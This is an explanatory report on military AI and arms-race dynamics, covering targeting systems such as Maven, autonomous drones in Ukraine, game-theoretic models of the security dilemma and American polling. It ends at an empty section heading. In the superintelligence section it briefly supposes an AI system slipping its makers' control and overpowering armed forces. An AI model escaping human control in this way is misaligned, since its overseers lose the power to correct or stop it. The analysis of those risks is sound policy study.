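# Military use of AI: does it provoke backlash or a stronger drive to lead, and how do rivals respond?

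## What military AI is, and what would count as backlash or as a race

Military AI is artificial intelligence used by or built for armed forces. It includes both a chatbot that drafts a supply officer's memo and a drone that picks its own target. Armed forces have worked on such systems for years, and the subject reached a wide public in 2026, when the United States used AI to help choose targets in its war with Iran. When a military visibly gains from AI, people may recoil and demand limits, or they may decide that their own country has to lead or at least keep up.

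The Iran war gave grounds for both backlash and a race. In the Council on Foreign Relations' panel discussion *AI Drones and the War in Iran*, one speaker said the campaign, with about 13,000 AI-assisted strikes in 38 days, showed the public and particularly other militaries how useful such systems are to a major power. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, critics of the strikes blamed overreliance on AI for targeting errors and civilian casualties. The same campaign can therefore give defence ministers a reason to buy such systems for their speed and voters a reason to object because of the casualties. The Pentagon's top AI officer has responded to calls for a slowdown in AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", as Graham reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026).

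### From office software to autonomous weapons

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) sorts the uses of military AI by whether the system takes a direct part in lethal force and by how much of the decision people hand over to the machine. A use can be high on one dimension and low on the other. For example, a program that reorders spare parts without asking anyone is highly automated but harms nobody, while a program that suggests a bombing target to an officer may still lead to deaths even though a person makes the decision.

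Office software ranks low on both. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial chatbots, to its troops, civilian staff and contractors for back-office work and other tasks. The portal now offers Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok, and officials plan to put such models on the secret and top-secret networks too (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Planning tools rely on similar data handling. The Pentagon learned from the Iran war that it needed a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of its munitions stocks, and it is now adding supply and readiness data to its main command software.

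Militaries use AI in intelligence analysis to read or watch more material than people have time for. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes Griselda, a Ukrainian text-analysis tool that extracts intelligence from group chats and intercepted Russian communications. That intelligence may help people decide where to fire, but Griselda does not fire weapons itself.

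Targeting support brings AI closer to the use of force. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, a product of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its fighting forces. The data company Palantir is the system's main software integrator. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies, pieces together how it works. The system gathers data that used to sit in separate programs, such as drone video, satellite pictures, radar and signals intelligence, and puts it on a single map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it from 179 sources in 2024. Computer-vision models then search the images for likely targets and mark each with a yellow box, and human analysts check the labels. When an operator selects a marked target, the system shows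 which aircraft or other weapons are in the area. An algorithm proposes and ranks them, and the operator can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike, then order the strike and watch the result on the same screen.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, let users of military systems ask questions in plain English. Anthropic's Claude has been used this way in Maven. A person familiar with its military use told CBS News that its main task was to sift and summarise intelligence reports, and that people kept control of targeting.

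Maven is thus a decision-support system, meaning software that analyses data and recommends actions for a person to accept or reject. It saves labour. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. Exercises are less demanding than war, but a difference that large explains why other armies are interested. Maven's use also now extends beyond targeting. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, wants it to cover logistics, budgets and the readiness of forces, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). This makes it harder for critics to oppose only the use of AI in target selection, because the same platform also does routine work such as counting ammunition.

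Some drones in Ukraine use AI differently, to guide themselves in the last seconds of flight. Pilots steer many of the drones there by live video, which Russian jamming can cut off just before impact. With one Ukrainian module that DroneXL (2026) describes, the operator marks a target from up to 1,000 metres away, and the drone locks on and finishes the attack by itself, even if it loses contact. A CSIS study of Ukraine, which draws on interviews with officials and manufacturers, puts the success rate at 70 to 80 per cent with autonomous navigation and 10 to 20 per cent without it. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports a failure, seen in footage from January 2024, in which a Russian Lancet drone locked onto an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last minute and hit a pile of debris.

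In all these cases a person has chosen the target. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A drone that killed three civilians near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 appears to fit this definition. According to The Insider, whose account follows a New York Times report, Russian operators sent the drone to the station, and it chose its own target there in the final stretch of its flight. Its makers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. It failed to get round a building and exploded nearby. The evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and investigators who examined the wreckage, so it is based on physical remains but comes from only one side in the war.

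In a possible earlier case, a Ukrainian manufacturer has confirmed that ten quadcopters killed two Russian soldiers in a single test about two years earlier, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). The quadcopters had been sent towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy whatever they met. McAuliffe (2026) notes in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that battles fought mainly by such machines have not yet happened, but she thinks they are plausible within a few years.

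Software guidance in the last seconds differs only slightly from full autonomy. With the Ukrainian module, a person picks the vehicle, while at Zaporizhzhia people picked the place and software chose what to hit there. Anyone drafting a ban on autonomous weapons, or a poll question about them, would have to decide whether each case counts as autonomous.

### Who reacts, and how it would show

Backlash here means opposition, provoked by military use of AI, that seeks to stop or limit that use or withhold the technology. The incentive to lead is a state's reason to adopt military AI sooner or more widely, either because it gives an advantage or because a rival may gain one. A race also requires at least two states, each speeding up because the other does. None of these can be observed directly, and the evidence for them differs from group to group.

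| Group | Signs of backlash | Signs of a stronger incentive to lead |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Poll answers against a use or for a ban; protests; votes for candidates who promise limits | Poll answers for adoption or higher spending, especially where a rival already has the system |
| Technology workers and companies | Petitions, resignations, refused contracts, terms that forbid certain uses | Bids for military work, versions for classified networks, looser terms |
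| Operators | Refusal to use a system; complaints to commanders; requests for stricter rules | Requests for more of it; use beyond what orders require |
| The government that holds the advantage | Laws or spending bans that restrict a use; longer testing | Larger budgets; shorter deadlines for fielding |
| Rival governments | Calls for limits, coupled with restraint in their own programmes | New budgets, fielded systems, copied designs |
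| States in treaty talks | Text that prohibits or restricts; signatures and ratifications | Votes against; text cut back to voluntary good practice |

Some of these signs need careful interpretation. Google, an early partner in Project Maven, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. That was backlash by any definition, and the Pentagon lost a supplier, but Palantir stepped in shortly afterwards and the programme grew. Anthropic's refusal in 2026 to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons also requires separating what the company did from what the armed forces could no longer do as a result.

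Budgets are better evidence than speeches, but they are approved in stages. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that Maven would become a program of record, a formally approved purchase with its own place in the Pentagon's budget. The request for fiscal year 2027 includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system, but that figure shows only what the Pentagon wants until Congress approves the money.

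Rival governments' responses are the hardest to interpret. Seeing a capability work in war may change a state's beliefs and plans, which is called a demonstration effect. The state may copy the system (emulation) or spend on jammers and decoys to defeat it. A state may also build a similar system for its own reasons. Ukraine, for example, wants machines at the front largely because Russia has far more soldiers, and it would want them whether or not Russia had AI. Calling a new weapon part of a race requires some evidence that the other side's progress prompted it.

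Backlash and the incentive to lead can also grow together. Suppose a voter would prefer that no country had autonomous weapons, would tolerate both her country and its rival having them, and most fears that only the rival will. She can consistently disapprove of such weapons and still want her country to build them if the rival is doing so. She might also back a treaty if she believed the other side would keep to it. Jungherr and colleagues allow for such reasoning when they suggest that people who distrust the major powers may see military AI as a necessity. Governments can reason the same way about each other, which is the root of the security dilemma, where one state's precautions make another feel less safe.

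Backlash and a race can also coexist in simpler ways. Engineers may refuse work that their government then buys elsewhere, and a public may accept AI in logistics but object to it in weapons. A single answer to whether "people" turn against military AI would miss these differences.

### Trust in a machine's advice

Operators' behavior needs separate terms, because how they use a system often has little to do with whether they approve of it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice more than its reliability warrants. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms, in which the user either fails to act because the machine gave no alert or acts on an alert that was wrong. Algorithm aversion is the rejection of a machine's advice even though it is reliable enough to follow. The paper's example of aversion is the USS Vincennes,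 the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overrode it.

Calibrated trust lies between automation bias and aversion. The operator relies on the system as far as its performance under the conditions of use justifies, and no further. A well-trained officer may avoid both errors.

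Soldiers' aversion to an AI system can look to outsiders like backlash against military AI. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) warn in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that operators bypass systems they do not trust. A soldier who switches off a drone's target recognition because it keeps locking onto rubble is judging that tool, and may well ask for a better one. The difference between distrusting a tool and opposing military AI also matters in treaty talks. A May 2025 draft from the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons calls for states to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". That clause would govern how soldiers use a machine without banning it.

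### Answers, effects and behaviour

A survey answer records what someone tells a pollster under a particular wording. In January 2026, Jungherr and colleagues had the polling firm Ipsos ask 9,000 people in nine countries about six uses of military AI, ranging from decision support without lethal force to fully autonomous killing. This design can show which uses people accept more readily and which other opinions go with acceptance, but not that those opinions cause it. Most respondents have never had to think about a targeting system, and their answers have no consequences for them.

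An experimental effect is the difference a researcher produces by changing one thing and holding the rest fixed. For example, half the respondents might read that a rival already has a weapon while the other half read nothing about the rival. If assignment was random, a gap in support between the halves comes from that sentence. Kahn and colleagues use this method to study trust. Their respondents identify a target, receive advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and may then change their answer. Someone who gives up a correct answer for a wrong recommendation has followed advice too readily, and the comparison with the human analyst helps separate trust in machines from a general willingness to take advice. The study also compares cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with members of the public. Cadets are not assigned to West Point at random, so a difference between the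 groups could come from their training or from the sort of person who applies.

Observed behaviour is what people and states do when the choice has consequences, such as signing or refusing contracts, spending money and fielding weapons. It is stronger evidence of whether an attitude changed anything, but it rarely shows why people acted. Harper reports a Pentagon official's figure that 1.7 million out of 3 million people had used GenAI.mil, about half a million of them nearly every day. A day later, Graham reported more than 2 million users in one week, so even a simple count depends on who is counting and how. Heavy use is also not the same as enthusiasm, because the armed services have made the portal their preferred AI system and people at work tend to use the software their employer gives them.

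## What theory predicts when one side gains from AI

When one military visibly gains from AI, its rivals have to respond before they know how it will use the advantage. Scholars studied this problem long before AI, but their models differ on the question that matters most for backlash, which is whether one state's restraint would calm its rival or let the rival pull ahead.

### The security dilemma

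*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978) starts from the fact that no authority above states makes and enforces rules for them. It illustrates the consequences with the Stag Hunt, a story from Rousseau. If all the hunters cooperate, they catch the stag and eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. In the military version, each state would most like nobody to arm, followed by being the only one armed, then everyone arming, and lastly being the only one unarmed. States may therefore arm even though they would all prefer that nobody did. A hunter who suspects that another will leave has reason to leave first, and voicing the suspicion makes the rest more nervous.

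States face further difficulties that the hunters do not. A friendly government can fall or change its mind. Many of the steps a state takes to become safer also make other states less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. A householder can put bars on his windows without threatening his neighbours, but Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and such a navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. When Germany built a strong fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, argued that it could open the way to the conquest of Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thinks Grey was half right. The German fleet was indeed directed against Britain, but the British often forgot that Germany's colonies and trade were at their mercy.

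In Jervis's view, fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma most strongly, so a state's behaviour depends heavily on what it stands to lose by waiting. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait to act until an aggressor on the Continent had shown his intentions. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, could not wait that long and claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' politics. Americans debating the hydrogen bomb also disagreed about how much their country could lose by waiting. Opponents of a crash programme thought the US was secure enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates expected catastrophe if the Soviets got the bomb first. In such decisions, leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which may differ from how vulnerable they are.

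A successful use of AI in war can make rivals feel more vulnerable. A foreign defence ministry that follows the Iran campaign learns little about American intentions, but it may well raise its estimate of what it would suffer against such a force without similar tools, which makes waiting look dangerous. Backlash has the opposite effect. Jervis expected the security dilemma to weaken when pressing concerns at home make arms more costly, because a government then gains less from exploiting its rival and loses more in an arms race. He also expected it to weaken when defence is easier than attack and when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Software makes defensive and offensive uses hard to tell apart. Maven's users count ammunition with it as well as choose targets, and an outsider cannot easily see which use is growing.

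Governments can also overlook the option of mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo about railways near the Persian-Afghan border. Its author compared the outcomes if only Britain built a line, if only Russia did, and if both did, and he favoured building. He never considered that neither might build. The Pentagon AI chief's warning against "unilateral disarmament" also leaves out the possibility that both sides hold back.

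The political scientist Charles Glaser has pointed out that making a rival feel less safe is not always a mistake, since a frightened rival may be easier to deter. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, takes up this point and argues that the harm comes when the rival responds and both sides end up no safer, or even worse off. For example, Germany became interested in chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on them, and the resulting use of gas increased suffering on both sides without giving either much military advantage.

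### Richardson's equations

Jervis explained the direction of these pressures but did not put numbers on them. Decades earlier Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician, had reduced an arms race to two equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the armament levels of two states, and dx/dt and dy/dt are how fast those levels change. The first term makes a state build faster the more arms its rival has, and k and l set how strongly each side reacts. The second term slows the buildup as a state's own arsenal grows, and a and b set how strongly. The last terms, g and h, are motives that would exist even if the rival had no arms, such as a grievance or an ambition. In *The impact of hostility on the stability of an arms race model*, k and l stand for mutual fear, and a and b for "internal brakes" on further increases.

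In Richardson's arms race model, a demonstrated gain from AI plausibly raises k and l, which measure how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms, because each unit of the rival's capability now looks more threatening. Backlash raises a or b, which measure the drag on each side's own buildup. Richardson attributed this drag to fatigue and expense, so including public or company opposition is a natural extension of his model.

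The levels stop changing when both right-hand sides equal zero. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* contain the solution:

x = (bg + kh) / (ab − kl)

y = (lg + ah) / (ab − kl)

This resting point is stable only if ab is larger than kl, meaning that the drag on the two sides outweighs their reactions to each other. The example below starts with a = b = 0.5, g = h = 1 and k = l = 0.3. These numbers are invented and the units are arbitrary, so only the comparisons matter.

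| Situation | First state (x) | Rival (y) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the gain: k = l = 0.3 | 5 | 5 |
| Both react more strongly: k = l = 0.4 | 10 | 10 |
| Only the rival reacts more strongly: k = 0.3, l = 0.4 | 6.2 | 6.9 |
| Both at 0.4, with backlash in the first state: a = 0.7 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| Rival follows its own plan: k = 0.4, l = 0, h = 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Same plan, with backlash in the first state: a = 0.7 | 7.1 | 10 |

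A modest rise in mutual reaction, from 0.3 to 0.4, doubles both arsenals from 5 to 10, and the two sides need about seven periods to make half of that increase. If the periods are years, the first budgets after a war would show only a small part of the eventual response. At 0.5 the arsenals grow steadily without limit, and above 0.5 they grow at an increasing rate. As the third row shows, a state whose own attitudes have not changed still builds more if its success has alarmed the other side.

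Backlash has a large effect if the rival is reacting to the first state. The first state drops from 10 to 4.7, slightly below its level before the gain. A little more than half of that drop comes from its own restraint. The rest comes from the rival cutting back in response to a smaller threat, which gives the first state less to react to. If the rival is following its own plan, this second effect disappears, and the first state falls only to 7.1. But it then trails the rival by 2.9, compared with 1.1 when the rival reacts. The same protest movement could therefore slow the whole competition or mostly weaken its own country, depending on whether the rival reacts. Determining whether China and Russia react to American AI or follow their own plans requires evidence beyond the equations.

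How the backlash enters the equations matters less than how strongly the two sides were already reacting to each other. If the backlash cancels the first state's own ambition (g falls from 1 to 0) and leaves the drag unchanged, the levels settle at 4.4 and 5.6, almost the same as before. With k and l at 0.6, opposition in one state would have to raise a above 0.72 before the levels could settle.

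Richardson also thought that disarmament without satisfaction would not last, because in his equations both sides would start building again if their arsenals vanished overnight while g and h stayed positive. Even two contented states, with g and h below zero, can race if they react strongly to each other and their arsenals are already large enough. Richardson suspected that much of what people blame as aggressive intentions "is really only defensiveness".

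The model cannot represent a government that sees backlash abroad as an opening and speeds up. Because k and l are positive, a state always builds less when the other side has less, and this government would need a negative coefficient. The states Jervis describes are afraid of exactly this kind of rival.

Richardson also tried a version in which each side reacts to the gap between the arsenals, replacing ky with K(y − x). This version always has a stable resting point, and he considered it inadequate because arms races do occur. Two equal states that only want to keep up settle at g/a, which is 2 in the example, the same level they would reach without a rival. If each side instead aims for a lead of 5 and K is 0.4, both settle at 6 and neither gets its lead. The difference between "we must keep pace" and "we must lead" may therefore be quite important for opinion about military AI, although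 politicians tend to use the two phrases interchangeably.

The historical evidence for Richardson's equations is limited. He tested them on the years before 1914, with France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. The four countries' combined defence budgets rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. He plotted each year's increase against the total, and the points lay close to a straight line whose slope implied that reaction far outweighed drag. But five annual budgets gave him only four points. He also assumed that the two alliances had identical coefficients and added their spending together, which made it impossible to tell who was reacting to whom. The same line could have appeared if each alliance had increased its spending at an accelerating pace for its own reasons. According to PRIO's *Lewis F Richardson*, Ron Smith finds some time-series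 evidence that models of this kind describe the military spending of India and Pakistan well.

### When each side wants an advantage over the other

The states in Richardson's model follow habits, whereas game theorists assume that each state picks the option that serves it best, given what the other may do. A simple way to model a wish for relative advantage is to assume that a state values its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Suppose that the multiple is 1 and that adopting a military AI system adds capability worth 3 and costs 2. The first state's payoffs are then as follows, and the rival's mirror them.

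| | Rival holds back | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 0 | −3 |
| State adopts | 1 | −2 |

The state gains 1 by adopting, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both adopt and end up at −2 when they could have had 0. In this prisoner's dilemma, unlike in the Stag Hunt, each side is tempted to defect even when it is certain that the other will cooperate. Jervis points out that defecting is the only rational choice if the two sides play once, but that cooperation becomes possible if they play repeatedly without a known end.

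The weight each state gives to its rival's capability determines whether adoption by both leaves them worse off. If that weight is below one third, both are better off than if neither had adopted. The weight doesn't affect the decision to adopt, because each state does better by adopting whether or not its rival does. Two states can therefore both arm and end up worse off without either responding to the other. If backlash raised the first state's cost above 3, that state would not adopt but its rival still would, leaving the first state with a payoff of −3.

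A rival's adoption becomes a reason to adopt only if falling behind hurts more than getting ahead helps. Suppose any state that is behind loses a further 2, and domestic opposition raises the cost of adoption to 3.5 in both countries. Adopting alone now yields −0.5, so neither state wants to go first. But if the rival adopts, holding back yields −5 and following yields −3.5. These payoffs turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. A voter has preferences of this kind if she would prefer a world without autonomous weapons but wants her country to have them if the rival does. Backlash in both countries can therefore make mutual restraint possible, but it doesn't guarantee it.

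### When racers cut corners on safety

In the theory discussed so far, adoption hurts only the side that falls behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), models a technology that can also cause a disaster for both sides, such as an accidental war. In each period, each of two states can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait and learn more. The powerful version is more likely to win the competition but also more likely to cause the disaster. Each state learns over time, partly by luck, so the laggard may catch up. A state's payoff is −1 for a disaster, 0 for winning, and between −1 and 0 for losing, depending on its enmity, meaning how much it minds the other's victory.

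A laggard waits if it is far behind or does not much mind losing. A hostile laggard that is only somewhat behind gambles on cutting corners, because that is its one chance to win. The paper compares this with a running race, where people who are neck and neck have little reason to cheat and people far behind have given up, but someone a little way back may be tempted. When enmity is high, the shared risk can therefore fall as the laggard catches up, whereas a clear lead is safer when enmity is moderate. Enmity is the only factor with a consistent effect, raising the risk wherever it makes a difference.

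A military that shows off its AI may discourage a weak rival by convincing it that it cannot win, but the same display could push a capable and hostile rival to field systems before it has finished testing them.

Safer technology can also increase the danger. In one of the paper's examples with low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if its chance of causing disaster on each attempt is below about 17 per cent. The laggard can hold back when the risk is somewhat higher, and the leader can too when it is above about 20 per cent. Lowering the risk per attempt from 18 to 16 per cent may therefore raise the overall chance of disaster. Further improvements eventually reduce the overall chance, and they do so sooner when enmity is high. These results are a best case, because where the model allows several outcomes, Stafford and colleagues report the one with the least risk.

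Nobody has tested the model on military AI, and rivalry is not the only reason armed forces cut corners. Scharre describes the V-22 Osprey, an American tiltrotor aircraft whose crashes during development killed 30 service members. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard that later caused a crash that killed 19. The programme manager blamed a funding deadline, which slowing a foreign competitor would not have changed. Scharre also sees pressures against cutting corners, since commanders want weapons that work and that they can control.

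### Superintelligence and the case against racing

Several recent papers take the idea of a shared disaster much further. They concern artificial superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human abilities in nearly every field. This is very different from software that ranks targets or steers a drone, but the papers are relevant because they challenge the belief that a state that expects a decisive advantage must race for it.

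Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Those who want the United States to race to build it share these premises, but Katzke and Futerman conclude from them that it should not. An advantage that large would give a rival grounds to attack data centres before the project is finished. If the system could overpower a superpower's armed forces, losing control of it would be fatal to its makers too. If they kept control, the few people in charge would hold overwhelming power over their own country, which could end the democracy that the project was supposed to protect.

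On this account the situation is a trust dilemma, also called a Stag Hunt. In the paper's example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, which supports the paper's argument that inspections need not be perfect. But this threshold depends heavily on the value of mutual restraint, and rises to one half if that value is 3 instead of 10.

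Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which the kind of state they assume would race. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they do not. Leaders who care only about national survival will build it. To prevent this, something has to lower the chance that China will build it, perhaps a treaty with inspections.

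Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a pause would serve a state's own interest. In their model two states either race, with an assumed 15 per cent chance that the winner loses control, or pause and avoid that risk. Racing raises a state's chance of winning. The central quantity is the cost of catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win, and it can be larger than 1. Four situations follow:

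- If the cost is low, both states race.
- If it is very high, both pause without needing to trust each other.
- In between there is a range in which each will pause only if the other does.
- If one state is well ahead, it may pause while the laggard carries on.

Under their formulas, the conditions for a pause are demanding. If the two states are level, the winner takes everything, and uncertainty about the technology is low, racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to about 82 per cent. In this case, a mutual pause can hold only if catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. A state would pause while its rival races only if catastrophe is about 8.9 times as bad. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the value of winning, the two thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9. More uncertainty about the technology also lowers them.

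Roussel and colleagues argue that leaders' estimate of the cost is rising, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the government safety institutes founded since 2023. That evidence looks weak for the United States in 2026. In September, President Trump declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Two of the moratorium paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. This may have influenced their selection of evidence, though it does not affect the algebra.

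### Where the assumptions differ

The models reach different conclusions largely because they start from different assumptions about what states want and what can go wrong.

| Model | What moves a state | Disaster shared by both sides | When restraint can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richardson | Fixed reactions to the rival, drag and its own motives | None | Drag outweighs reaction |
| Relative-advantage game, simple form | Its own capability minus a multiple of the rival's | None | Adoption costs more than it brings |
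| Stafford and colleagues | Winning first and avoiding disaster | Always worse than losing | Enmity is low, or deployment is risky enough |
| Katzke and Futerman | Survival | War or loss of control | Each side trusts the other enough |
| Roussel and colleagues | A safe win and avoiding catastrophe | At least as bad as losing, with no upper limit | The cost of catastrophe is high enough |

The arguments for a pause depend on a disaster that both sides would share, and most military AI in use today does not threaten one. When a targeting system mislabels a building, the people inside it die, and the government that ordered the strike faces criticism at most. This gives rivals no reason for restraint. The exceptions are uses that could start or escalate a war between major powers. Rendall and colleagues worry about AI in decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and about two governments that each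 overestimate their chances because nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles. The Stag Hunt describes such uses reasonably well, but the relative-advantage game or Richardson's equations seem closer to the truth for the rest.

Katzke and Futerman do not extend their optimism to military AI in general. They expect arms control for it to fail because its military and civilian uses look almost the same and both are spread throughout the economy. A superintelligence project would be easier to spot because it would need enormous data centres.

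The models also differ on how much winning is worth. A decisive advantage requires a lasting lead, and Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, doubts that there will be one. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Such fast imitation does not clearly favour restraint. In the moratorium model, a smaller prize makes a pause easier to sustain. In Jervis's terms, a quick follower also has less to fear from waiting, but a leader that expects its rival to catch up soon may hurry to use its advantage.

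Finally, these models mostly treat each state as a single player, but backlash begins inside states, among voters and engineers whose payoffs differ from their government's. Roussel and colleagues list this simplification among their model's limits and mention the four-year American election cycle as one reason short-term choices may depart from the national interest.

### Is it an arms race?

Scharre thinks "arms race" is the wrong name for what is happening with military AI. AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to a missile, and much of its military value may come indirectly through a stronger economy. His main objection rests on a definition from the political scientist Michael Wallace, under which an arms race requires abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more states, caused by their rivalry and not by domestic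 forces. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation and growth in a race at above 10 per cent, sometimes as high as 20 to 25 per cent. By comparison, the four powers in Richardson's data raised their combined budgets by about 3 per cent in 1910, 5 per cent in 1911, 11 per cent in 1912 and 21 per cent in 1913, before adjusting for inflation.

Scharre compared this standard with a Bloomberg Government estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget. He held the same view in October 2025, when he told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview for 80,000 Hours that the competition was "clearly not an arms race". He put AI at roughly 1 per cent of the budget, again citing a Bloomberg estimate that was some years old, and added that the Joint Strike Fighter was the Pentagon's real priority, whatever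 its leaders said.

The objection holds against the claim that AI is driving up total military spending. At 1 per cent of the budget, AI spending would have to grow sixfold in a single year to lift overall growth from 5 to 10 per cent. The objection is less convincing about AI itself, because spending on a small item can double every year and remain small. Spending is also a poor measure of what software can do. If 20 soldiers with Maven can match a targeting cell of more than 2,000, a small amount of spending on software may change the military balance more than a squadron of aircraft.

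The verdict on AI spending would change if the 2026 budget documents showed sustained growth above Wallace's threshold. Starting from $5 billion in 2020, annual growth of 10 per cent after inflation would bring spending to just under $10 billion by fiscal year 2027, and growth of 25 per cent would bring it to about $24 billion. The Pentagon has requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion system, almost half of Bloomberg's figure for all AI research in 2020. That suggests fast growth, but the request covers only two programmes and may include costs that Bloomberg did not count. Scharre said in the interview that the Pentagon had no good figure for its AI spending. The total also depends heavily on whether it includes the full price of a drone or only the software inside it. Wallace's test also requires comparable figures over time for a rival such as China.

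Official slogans and descriptions of a race don't show how much faster any country is spending. For example, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced a strategy in January 2026 to make the US military an "AI-first" force, and a commentary from Notre Dame's Kroc Institute describes the United States and China as actively racing.

Scharre prefers the terms "security dilemma" and, in the 2025 interview, "adoption competition". By his estimate, the US military is at least five years behind the best available AI, so a lead of a few months for American laboratories makes little difference. Armed forces gain more from working out how to use the technology. If he is right, the most valuable thing a rival can learn from a war like the one in Iran is how to organise people around software, and copying that may hardly show up in its budget.

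Scharre accepts that an arms race in speed is possible. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, asked what the United States would do if its competitors let machines make decisions faster than people could, even if those decisions were bad. Each side might then automate more than it wants to in order to keep up, and both could lose control of how a war escalates or ends. A test based on spending would not detect this. Scharre also advises governments not to declare an AI arms race, because a rival that believes them may skimp on testing. American officials have not always been so careful, as when the US Air Force's acquisition chief, Will Roper, wrote in 2020 that "the only thing worse than fearing AI itself is fearing not having it".

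## Survey experiments: how public opinion changes when a rival has the same weapons

Many Americans seem to share Roper's fear of lacking weapons that rivals have. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that studies how the United States can compete in AI, surveyed 3,128 US adults between 25 April and 5 May 2025. In *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, Vigers and Lall report that 48 per cent opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39 per cent supported it. When asked to suppose that other nations developed such weapons first, 53 per cent wanted the United States to develop them and 32 per cent did not. Strong support roughly doubled, from 12 to 25 per cent, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*. The headline mentions China, but Gallup describes the question as being about other nations in general.

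### Asking the same people twice

Because the same people answered both questions, the change cannot come from differences between samples. The undecided share barely changed, from 13 to 15 per cent, so the net movement was mostly from opposition to support. At least a third of the people who first opposed the weapons stopped opposing them, since opposition fell from 48 to 32 per cent.

The reason they moved is less clear, because Gallup had no comparison group that answered the original question twice or considered some other new circumstance. When a pollster repeats a question with one detail changed, respondents can infer that the pollster thinks the detail is important, and some will change their answer for that reason alone. Others may stick to their first answer to seem consistent, which would hide part of a real effect. The word "first" also combines two ideas, that a rival has the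 weapons and that the United States is behind, so a respondent who wants to keep pace and one who wants to lead could both say yes.

Many respondents had probably already thought about rivals having such weapons. In the same survey, 87 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within two decades. These people may have had rivals in mind when they answered the first question. The second question then worked as a reminder. A reminder of something else, such as a drone mistaking a family's car for a military vehicle, might have shifted their opinions in the opposite direction.

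Support for matching a rival's weapons did not extend to speeding up AI development in general. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that some 80 per cent of Gallup's respondents wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9 per cent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. That question was not about weapons, so the two results do not contradict each other, but the 53 per cent is not evidence of a public mandate for faster AI development in general.

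### Different questions in 2026

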